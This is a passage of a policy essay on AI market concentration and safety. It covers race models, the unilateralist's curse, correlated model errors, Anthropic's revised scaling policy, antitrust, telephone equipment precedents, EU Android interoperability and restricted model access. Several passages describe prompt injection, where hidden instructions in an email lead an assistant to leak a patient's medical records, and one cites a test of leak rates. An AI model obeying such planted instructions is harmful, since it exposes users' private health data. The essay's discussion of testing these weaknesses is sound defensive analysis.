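as long as μ is less than en. Above that point, every team chooses full safety. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to two and five teams.

| What teams know | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
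| Everyone's capability | 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| Only their own capability | 1 | 0.5 | 56% | 72% |
| Only their own capability | 6 | 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.5% |

More teams usually mean more danger, but the last row is an exception. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every case, and companies can reduce enmity without merging, for example by sharing discoveries or working on joint projects.

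The model is less helpful for judging whether a monopolist would be careful. It assumes that the only drawback of safety is that it makes a team less likely to win the race, so a team without rivals would choose full safety. A real monopolist could still save money by dismissing safety staff. The model also assumes a single prize, which doesn't fit ordinary AI products well, since many providers can sell models to health apps at the same time.

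### One mistaken release

Several labs can cause harm even if they don't compete and all want the best for the public. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the group.

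Suppose five labs have each developed a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single lab.

The labs could reduce this risk by taking it into account. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else valued the item less. Experienced bidders lower their bids to compensate. Similarly, a lab that sees four others holding back could ask what they know before it goes ahead. If each of the five labs demanded enough extra evidence to cut its chance of error to 2%, the chance of a harmful release would be just under 10%, although the labs would probably also hold back some safe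 models. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* likewise objects to the idea that the curse afflicts all agents, however they reason.

Alternatively, the labs could agree that nobody releases such a model unless at least two of the five judge it safe. The chance of a harmful release would then be about 8%, slightly lower than with a single lab. The curse is therefore a reason to consult others before a dangerous release, and merging the labs is only one way to do that.

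### Later race models

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the total toward speed and raises the risk. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. Consolidation can help in some settings, but so can regulating resources, binding commitments, and cautious public entry into the race.

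*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares having fewer competing labs with having a common rule for all of them. It models labs during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize.

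| Arrangement | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs follow a common rule on research | 69 months | 6% |

Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so none of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. Comparing the rows is more informative. Removing one of three labs lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, while a common rule lowers it by 69 points and keeps all three in business. When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%. By the same logic, a single lab would slow down because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the danger to its own business, but it would also face no competition on prices, products or behavior.

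Rivals may slow down even without a rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose AI becomes dangerous when it gets ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or pace themselves. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. This restraint depends on the disaster hurting the firms themselves, and a wrong answer that harms a few patients may cost a provider too little to have the same effect.

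Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, but Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when teams knew nothing about one another. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose a safety level once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep adjusting their speed. A team that chooses once has a reason to cut corners when it learns that a rival is close, whereas firms that can adjust know that a rival will respond if it sees a breach. Labs release models repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 468* that another analysis of two competing firms, *Racing to Ruin*, similarly finds that a coordinated slowdown needs both transparency and trust.

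People seem to take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had pairs of players compete for at least five rounds, after which the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. Players who fell behind made more unsafe choices. A market with one leader and several desperate followers could therefore be more dangerous than you would expect from its small number of serious competitors.

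### One error in every product

The main safety argument against central control is that a provider's failures spread as widely as its corrections. Vipra and Korinek describe how a biased or mistaken model could pass the same error to firms in many industries, which might not notice until the effects appeared across the economy. An attacker who tampered with the training data could reach all those firms at once. If the provider cut off access, any business without an alternative would stop working.

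A single provider's values would also be hard to avoid. A patient who thinks a health app is too cautious can now try another app, and the startup that built it can try another model. If one provider set the rules for every app and model, the patient would get the same refusal everywhere, and nobody could compare the results with those of a different rule. Overcaution can harm people too, as when a hospice nurse can't find out which dose of a painkiller is dangerous.

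Marciniak argues that a company's private rules most threaten people's rights when the service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get an effective review of them. A central safety provider could easily meet all four conditions. Citizens can vote out a government that bans a type of medical advice, and courts can review the ban, but a patient usually has no contract with the model's provider and may not know its name.

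Controlling AI could also give a company political power. In the rewriting experiment on gun control, GPT-5.6 Luna shifted the apparent position of texts almost entirely in one direction. If one company supplied most writing tools, a similar tilt could affect what legislators hear from the public, including about how to regulate that company. With several providers, different tilts might partly cancel out. Vipra and Korinek also warn that a concentrated industry has more money at stake in regulation, and therefore more reason to lobby, which could weaken the government's ability to enforce safety rules.

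Concentration also doesn't necessarily slow development. Vipra and Korinek point out that a few companies with monopoly profits could afford larger training runs than many companies with thin margins, and might reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Do separate providers make separate mistakes?

Having many providers protects against shared failure only if they fail in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. Their data covered 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and 349 models and 12,032 questions from Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

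On HELM, the two models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would tempt anyone. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. If the startup replaces one leading model with another, it may therefore keep many of the same mistakes.

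Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 resumes for 30 jobs and simulated a market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get no interview. If each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% would get none, and if all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would. Using a variety of models therefore left far fewer applicants without interviews than using one model did, but far more than independent decisions would have. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable. In a second simulation, where each firm hired one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favored applicants could choose among several offers.

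More recent evidence supports this. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The models' training data may have included the answers to some of the questions, which makes the exact figures less reliable.

There is more dispute over whether different models also produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They represented the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

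*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 70% to 72%, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded the 80% level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so an effect remained. But neither group compared the models with people answering the same requests, so this evidence does not yet show whether AI narrows the range of ideas.

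Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river, but asking for variety in the prompt reliably made answers more diverse. A developer can therefore widen a model's range of ideas more easily than remove an error that all the leading models make.

### One careful provider or ten weaker ones

Suppose a single provider has a 2% chance each year of releasing a model with a serious flaw. Ten smaller providers, with fewer specialists, have a 4% chance each, and each supplies a tenth of all products. If their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one provider has a flaw is

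1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

For flaws to reach more than half of all products, at least six of the ten providers must have one in the same year. The chance of that is

Σ C(10, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to 10

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k providers out of ten. The sum is about 0.0000007, or less than one in a million. With the single provider, both chances are 2%.

Central control is safer when one weak provider is enough to cause the harm. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it, so they can succeed even if nine out of ten providers refuse. Having many providers is safer when the harm comes from many products failing together. If one model in ten gives dangerous advice about ibuprofen, hospitals can probably treat the extra patients, and pharmacists may notice that one app disagrees with the others. If every app gives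 the same dangerous advice, hospitals may run out of beds, and comparing apps won't reveal the error.

Suppose the ten providers can also share a flaw, perhaps because they trained on the same mistaken medical texts. In the next table, each provider's total risk stays at 4%, but the portion that comes from a flaw affecting all ten at once varies.

| Arrangement | At least one provider has a flaw | Flaws reach over half of products | Average share of products affected |
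|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten providers, no shared flaws | 34% | Under one in a million | 4% |
| Ten providers, 1% chance of a shared flaw | 27% | 1% | 4% |
| Ten providers, 2% chance of a shared flaw | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| Ten providers, all flaws shared | 4% | 4% | 4% |

A 1% chance of a shared flaw makes widespread failure more than 10,000 times as likely as before. At 2%, the ten providers no longer have any advantage over the single one. If they share all their flaws, they are worse by every measure in the table, because they are less careful than the single provider and no more varied.

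The table needs a figure for how often providers fail at the same time. Kim and colleagues' 60% can't be used for this, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. An assessor could estimate the missing figure by running 1,000 safety tests on two models. If each model fails 40 tests and their failures are independent, they should fail only one or two of the same tests. If they fail 20 of the same tests, half of each model's failures are shared. People should check the results, because Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge often accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

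### Anthropic's promise to pause

The single provider in the example is safer only while its risk stays near 2%. If it cuts its safety staff and its risk rises to 10%, so does the chance of a widespread failure. Anthropic is a useful test of how long a provider's promises last, because it has made safety central to its public identity.

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. On February 24, 2026, it replaced the policy with a version that omits this commitment.

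Anthropic gave several reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

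Gan's model supports only part of this reasoning. When one of three labs slows to the coordinated pace, the others cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is only 27% of what a common rule would achieve, but the risk still falls, whereas Anthropic warned that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic might still be right if a lab that falls behind can no longer do useful safety research or influence its rivals, since Gan's model includes neither effect. Rivals might also speed up in response to a slight slowdown if the commercial prize were smaller.

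Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still provides for risk reports, external review and commitments related to competitors, and *Version 3.4*, in effect since July 8, has the same main parts. These may help outsiders judge the company's decisions, but they don't replace a promise to stop. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. Their reaction is good evidence that Anthropic has lost trust, but weaker evidence about how safe its models are.

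Even without domestic competitors, a monopolist would have investors, foreign rivals and costs to cut, all of which could push it to abandon a safety promise. A supporter of central control could argue that Anthropic gave up its promise because it had rivals, and a monopolist may face less of that pressure at home. But its customers would have nowhere else to go if it became careless. Anthropic was able to withdraw its main safety promise by publishing a new document, so anyone who wants to rely on a single provider needs an outside way to hold it to its promises, such as a public safety law.

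### Agreeing on limits without merging

Companies can also cooperate on safety while remaining separate. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier," or slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support. They also report critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the existing companies. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't.

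On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. Gan expects such audits to reduce risk somewhat by increasing safety work, but not to slow the race. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because the labs offset part of the extra safety by racing faster.

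The labs could also agree to slow down, but in Gan's model a voluntary agreement wouldn't last. Each lab would gain by speeding up again while the others held back, so a limit would have to be binding on every lab.

Such agreements can conflict with antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from jointly limiting what they sell. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2021), mainly under EU law. The EU can exempt an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, but only if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. The companies would have to show, for example, why sharing test results wouldn't be enough.

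American courts have been wary of safety as a defense in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Joint research and technical standards get more favorable treatment. Gan cites US Department of Justice guidance that it will weigh the benefits of qualifying projects against their harm to competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities fits that approach much better than an agreement to delay products, and an agreement on prices doesn't fit it at all.

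Vipra and Korinek want competition authorities to say clearly which safety agreements they will allow, because companies' agreements to reduce environmental damage have sometimes faced problems under competition law. They also warn that labs evaluating one another's models could agree to be lenient. An independent evaluator would reduce that risk and could keep each lab's commercial secrets from its rivals.

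The effect on the health startup also depends on what the providers agree on. If they agree only on tests for biological weapons and on when to release more capable models, each can still decide how to answer a patient's question about ibuprofen. If they also agree on which medical questions to refuse, the startup will get the same refusal from all of them, just as it would from a monopolist.

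## Judging a safety reason for keeping rivals out

A company may say that safety requires it to stop a rival's product from doing something its own product can do. This may be true, and the restriction may also protect the company's sales. An assessor can seldom prove which motive mattered more to the executives, but can more easily check two things, as American regulators learned to do with telephones: whether the restriction prevents a real harm, and whether a narrower one would work as well.

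### The telephone company's coupler

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran the long-distance network and most local telephone service in the United States, and its subsidiary Western Electric made the telephones. AT&T forbade customers to attach any device that the telephone company had not supplied. It argued that it was responsible for the network and therefore had to control everything connected to it. A faulty device could indeed send a high voltage down the line and injure a repair worker, or send a signal strong enough to spill into other people's calls.

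The Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear the caller, could do neither. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T, nevertheless upheld the ban in 1955 because the cup made speech less clear. A federal appeals court overturned that decision in *Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (1956). The court noted that a caller could produce the same muffled sound by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that only the two people on the call would notice. It held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental."

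The *Carterfone* decision of 1968 went further. Thomas Carter sold a cradle that let someone on a two-way radio talk to someone on the telephone. The user placed an ordinary handset in it, and it passed on the sound without any electrical connection to the network. The FCC found that the device did no harm and that AT&T's ban was unlawful because it covered harmless and harmful devices alike. Telephone companies could still keep out equipment that actually caused harm.

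In 1969, AT&T dropped the ban and let customers wire another company's equipment into the network, but only through a protective coupler that AT&T supplied and charged for. AT&T's own equipment didn't need one. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1970 that uncontrolled connections could damage the network, but that published standards with a certification program could protect it as well as couplers.

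The FCC adopted such a program in 1975, and it was fully in force by the end of the decade. The rules defined harm as electrical danger to telephone workers, damage to the company's equipment, faults in its billing machines, or worse service for other people. Manufacturers had their products tested against published limits and registered them with the FCC. Anyone could then plug a registered device into a phone jack.

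| Period | Who set the standard? | Who tested against it? | Did it apply to AT&T's own equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1968 | AT&T | Nobody, as AT&T banned all outside devices | No |
| Couplers, from 1969 | AT&T | Nobody, as every outside device needed a coupler | No |
| Registration, from the late 1970s | The FCC | Manufacturers and laboratories, with FCC review | Yes |

The danger to the network was much the same in all three periods, but under the registration program a competitor could read the standard, test its product and prove AT&T wrong about it. The program also made AT&T's concern more credible where it was justified, because a device that failed the test was dangerous by a standard AT&T hadn't chosen.

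### What the DMA allows a gatekeeper to restrict

The DMA contains a similar exception. Article 6(7) requires the owner of a designated operating system to let other companies use, free of charge, the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The owner may still take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to stop this access from compromising the integrity of the system, its virtual assistant or the features themselves. It must justify those measures.

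Suppose a phone maker fears that the health startup's app will crash the phone by running too many tasks at once. Limiting the number of tasks would probably prevent this, so a complete ban wouldn't be strictly necessary. A limit so low that the app couldn't answer a question about ibuprofen might be disproportionate. The phone maker has to supply evidence for the limit, and the startup doesn't have to prove that its app is harmless.

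The European Commission interpreted this exception narrowly in March 2025, when it told Apple how to let other companies' headphones, watches and similar devices work with the iPhone. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an article by the competition scholar Alba Ribera Martínez, explains the Commission's reasoning. The Commission distinguished integrity from security and privacy, finding that the legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but settled on integrity alone.

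The Commission also ruled that Apple couldn't choose which companies would benefit, because the law didn't call for examining each one. Apple couldn't restrict a company merely on the grounds that only Apple could be trusted. The Commission called trust "a subjective assessment exclusively within the gatekeeper's control," which outsiders couldn't verify. A record of past conduct, such as the broken contracts that OpenAI cited against Cursor's new owner, is easier to verify.

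### The Android decision

The Commission's order of July 16, 2026, on opening 11 Android features gave Google more discretion than Apple had received. The order was a legally binding specification decision, which spells out how a gatekeeper must comply. But such proceedings don't decide whether the company has already broken the law and can't lead to fines, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

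Google may require a certificate for five of the features. The table follows the European Commission's own list.

| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certificate allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open over the current screen and use what it shows | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Respond to its own name, even when the screen is off | No |
| Centralized access to app data | Search data that apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
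| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help without being asked, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate another app in a separate window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
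| System-level on-device models | Use the models built into Android, with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user is not looking at it | No |

Other sources count the features differently. An earlier Wolters Kluwer post gives the number as nine in the April draft, while Ribera Martínez counts 13 in the draft and 12 in the final decision. The twelfth appears to be integration with Google's own services, which the Commission's list includes under structured on-device integration. That feature gives rivals access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone.

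A rival assistant must be able to listen for its own name, known as hotword detection, by the main deadline of August 1, 2027. Only the requirement that several assistants can listen at once has a later deadline, August 1, 2028. Ribera Martínez, however, gives the later date for hotword detection as a whole, and the Commission says in its press release that users will start to benefit "as of July 2027."

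An assistant that earns the certificate becomes a "Qualified AI assistant." Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027, so that the Commission and other companies can comment. It must publish final terms by May 1, accept applications from that day, and finish each assessment within four weeks. If the health startup applied on May 1, it should have an answer by May 29, about two months before the main deadline. Google may set conditions for privacy, security and integrity, but not commercial ones.

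Accounts of who will certify apps differ in emphasis. The European Commission says independent third parties will do it "along with Google," whereas PPC Land mentions only independent certifiers. According to Ribera Martínez, who cites the decision paragraph by paragraph, either Google or a trusted certification authority can issue the certificate. Google approves that authority, can revoke certificates, and appoints the body that hears appeals. An outside certifier may therefore work independently day to day while still depending on Google for its position.

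Google can also temporarily suspend a qualified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that could cause serious and immediate harm to users. This power makes sense for emergencies, since an assistant that is emptying people's bank accounts has to be stopped before a legal dispute can be resolved. But a mistaken suspension could ruin a small company before it wins an appeal.

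### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google argued in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants can already use Android's capabilities safely, with phone makers helping to vet them. Google said the order would give outside apps powerful permissions without those safeguards. It also cited a warning from the EU's cybersecurity agency that "security fundamentals matter more than ever in the age of AI."

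The risk is real, because an assistant with screen automation can open a patient's email, read a message and act on it. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward the patient's medical records, a poorly protected assistant might follow it. Ordinary apps can't do this, because Android keeps them apart from one another. A phone maker that has examined an assistant before installing it may well have caught such a weakness.

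However, phone makers vet only assistants from companies they agree to do business with. The health startup could build the most secure assistant on the market and still have nobody to examine it. The certificate gives such a company somewhere to apply, so it answers much of Google's objection for the five restricted features.

Google's objection is stronger for ambient data, which isn't on the restricted list even though it includes live sound, pictures and screen contents. Users must consent to this access under the same conditions as for Google's services, and EU privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply. Google also keeps its general right to take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. But users who consent to an assistant hearing a conversation may be unable to judge how well the company protects the recording.

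Apple (2026) described the risks in more detail in its response to the draft, warning about unauthorized or accidental recording by voice-activated assistants, access to data and control over apps, and conflicts with EU cybersecurity rules. Apple has an interest in the outcome, since the Commission could later impose similar duties on the iPhone. But engineers can test its warning about accidental recording by counting how often each assistant, including Google's, mistakes ordinary speech for its name. If each does so once a week, a phone with five assistants will start recording by mistake about five times a week.

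*Guidance to Google for AI Interoperability on Android* (2026), from the technology blog Daring Fireball, warns that rival assistants will drain batteries and send private data to their makers' servers. It also claims that Google is not allowed to apply any checks or oversight to them, but the certificate and the power of suspension contradict this. Google may also restrict background activity if it applies the same transparent rules to its own apps. For example, a strict battery limit would be acceptable if it also applied to Gemini.

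The blog's better argument concerns the makers of other apps. Under its reading of the decision, an app that shares data with Gemini would have to share it with every other assistant that has system-level access. A bank that had examined Gemini and trusted only Gemini would then have to share data with all of them or none. The user would still have to agree, but the bank might know more about the risks than the user.

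On September 28, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert. Filing the case doesn't by itself suspend the order. Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, reports Google's warning that rivals could see people's personal search queries, but that warning concerns the separate order to share search data. Google has to support its two claims separately, because evidence that search queries can identify people wouldn't show that a certified assistant is unsafe on a phone.

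### The opposite complaint

Ribera Martínez thinks the Commission gave Google too much control. The five restricted features are mainly the ones that let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it. Without a certificate, a rival assistant can therefore respond when the user says its name but can't do much of what makes Gemini useful.

Some of the conditions are also hard to measure. An assistant may have to show "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks," and its developer may have to keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether an assistant is adequately hardened, while a test can settle whether a telephone exceeds a voltage limit. If Google decides whether an assistant qualifies, a rival will find it hard to prove the decision wrong.

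The condition on reasoning is especially questionable as a safety rule. A simple assistant that only checks medicines against a patient's prescriptions may be safer than a general one, because an attacker can make it do fewer things. If Google read the condition strictly, it could reject the health startup's assistant for being too simple. A better rule would require the assistant to do its own task without leaking data or taking actions the patient didn't request.

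Ribera Martínez sees a contradiction with the Apple decision, in which the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper assess companies one by one. The article's most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones. That would be a good reason for stricter conditions, since a faulty agent may send a message to the wrong person or order medicine the patient doesn't need, while faulty headphones may play the wrong sound. But the greater risk doesn't explain why Google should appoint the people who hear appeals against its own decisions. The FCC accepted that bad equipment could harm the telephone network and still took the testing away from AT&T.

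The article also criticizes the standard for suspending an assistant, because the decision doesn't specify how strong a "consistent body of evidence" must be. Google has previously used its Play Protect security service to disable apps remotely, and its automated systems have sometimes flagged harmless apps. An assessor would want to know how often Google suspends assistants, how long the suspensions last, and how many it later reverses.

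Outsiders may also see less of Google's compliance than the April draft would have allowed. The draft required Google to provide public versions of five kinds of report, some of them monthly. The final decision requires one automatically, a report on each finished feature, and the others only if the Commission asks. Ribera Martínez compares the draft to a fire alarm, which lets anyone who sees smoke call for help, and the final version to a police patrol, which depends on officers passing by. (Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the comparison in 1984 to describe how Congress oversees government agencies.)

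The final decision also drops some of the draft's requirements to open particular APIs and requires Google to provide equivalent abilities instead. This makes compliance harder to check, because someone has to compare the rival assistant with Gemini on many tasks, whereas an outside developer can test a documented API by calling it. But the looser wording also means Google couldn't comply by opening an API that technically works but gives rivals worse results, an advantage the article doesn't weigh.

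The Commission can still comment on the draft certification terms, and Google must report to it on progress for two years. The companion order on search data relies more on outside auditors. According to PPC Land, each company that receives the data must undergo an independent audit within six months and another every year. A similar audit of Google's certification decisions would address much of Ribera Martínez's criticism without admitting unsafe assistants.

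### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Safety restrictions can also apply to a model itself. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to all its paying customers but limited a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to partners in its Project Glasswing program. Anthropic's stated concern was cybersecurity. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help companies repair them but can also help criminals exploit them, so Anthropic gave defenders access first.

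Besanson's *The Inference Bottleneck* counts about 12 partners, including Google and Microsoft. It calls this arrangement tiered access and measures it with two numbers. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in ability between the restricted and public models, divided by the restricted model's ability. If the restricted model solves 80 of 100 security problems and the public one solves 56, τ is 24/80, or 0.30. Partner exclusivity, κ, is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model.

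Besanson puts τ at 0.25 to 0.40 for cybersecurity and κ at 0.95, so their product is between 0.24 and 0.38. The proposal treats the arrangement as possible discrimination if the product is above 0.2, unless the provider has been transparent about it. The figure for κ looks too low, because Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and limiting access to 12 partners would exclude over 99.99% of them. Correcting κ barely changes the product, which was already above the threshold.

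A high product means only that the restriction could benefit the provider. Besanson sets three conditions to separate safety reasons from commercial ones. The provider must publish its reason before it enforces the restriction. It must include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, so it can't leave out competitors for commercial reasons. It must also publish the technical conditions for a wider release and review them periodically. Besanson judged that Anthropic met all three in April 2026.

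The first condition is the easiest to confirm, because Anthropic published its purpose at the start. The restriction also fits that purpose reasonably well, since Mythos was much stronger than Opus 4.7 at cybersecurity. But Mythos is a general model, and a company that wanted it for medical questions lost access too. Anthropic would have to show why it couldn't offer the model with its hacking abilities blocked. It might answer that users can get around such blocks, and tests could measure how often they succeed.

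I find Besanson's evidence on partner selection less convincing. The paper treats Google and Microsoft as competitors in foundation models, although it says elsewhere that Microsoft has no such model of its own. Both companies have also invested in Anthropic and sell its models through their clouds, so admitting them doesn't show that Anthropic would admit a rival from which it earns nothing. The better comparison is with applicants that Anthropic left out. A small company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals may need to find flaws in its code as urgently as Microsoft does, and an assessor should ask whether such a company could apply and on what grounds Anthropic would refuse it.

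Anthropic met the third condition by committing to a broad release once it had adequate safeguards. That commitment means little if the company can keep redefining "adequate." Anthropic could make it firmer by naming a test and the score at which it would widen access. The test could measure, for example, how often outside experts can get the model to write a working attack.

Access to a restricted model can also change quickly, so Besanson recommends a new assessment at every release. In November 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2. To find out how much the gap has narrowed, an assessor could give Fable 5.2 the security tests that separated the April models. If it matches Mythos Preview, ordinary customers now have the security capability that the partners had in April. The assessor would then measure any remaining gap between Fable 5.2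 and Mythos 5.2. With κ still at 0.95, a gap of 0.10 would give a product of 0.095, well below Besanson's threshold.

All three conditions concern how a provider runs its program, and a provider could meet them with a restriction that protects nobody. Besanson's appendix adds the missing factor, the share of expected harm that the restriction prevents. Suppose unrestricted release would cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks, and a restriction prevents 60% of it, or $300 million. If excluded customers lose $100 million of benefits, the restriction is worthwhile. But a safety reason that was sound at the start can stop being sound if another company releases an equally capable model to everyone. The restriction may then prevent only 10% of the damage, or $50 million, which is less than the $100 million that excluded customers lose.

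### Five questions for a safety claim

The telephone cases, the DMA and Besanson's conditions suggest five questions. They apply to a phone feature, an API or a restricted model.

1. What specific harm does the restriction prevent, and who would suffer it?
2. What evidence shows that the rival's product would cause this harm?
3. Could a less restrictive measure prevent it about as well?
4. Does the company apply the same rule to its own product?
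5. Can someone the company doesn't control review the decision?

A company can fail one question and still have a valid concern. In an emergency, for example, it may have to act before anyone can review the evidence, and an assessor should then expect a short restriction and a prompt review. The third question is often the most useful for judging vague claims. When Meta complained that rival assistants strained WhatsApp's systems, for instance, an assessor could reply that Meta could have limited the number of messages.

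Suppose a phone maker refuses to let the health startup's assistant search for prescriptions in other apps. The phone maker's own assistant already does this. In its letter to the startup, the phone maker says only that "unvetted access to health data presents unacceptable risks."

The letter doesn't answer the first question, because it names no harm that anyone could test. When the startup asks for details, the phone maker explains that an attacker could hide instructions in an email to a patient. The assistant might read the email while searching for prescriptions and send the patient's list of medicines to the attacker. This is a specific harm, and a serious one for a patient who takes medicine for HIV or depression.

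As evidence, the phone maker presents a test with 1,000 such emails, in which the startup's assistant leaked the list 30 times. That is a real weakness, and the startup would be wrong to dismiss the concern as an excuse. The phone maker hadn't planned to test its own assistant, but does so when the assessor insists, and that assistant leaks the list 24 times. A difference of six in 1,000 could easily be due to chance, so the results give no good reason to treat the two assistants differently.

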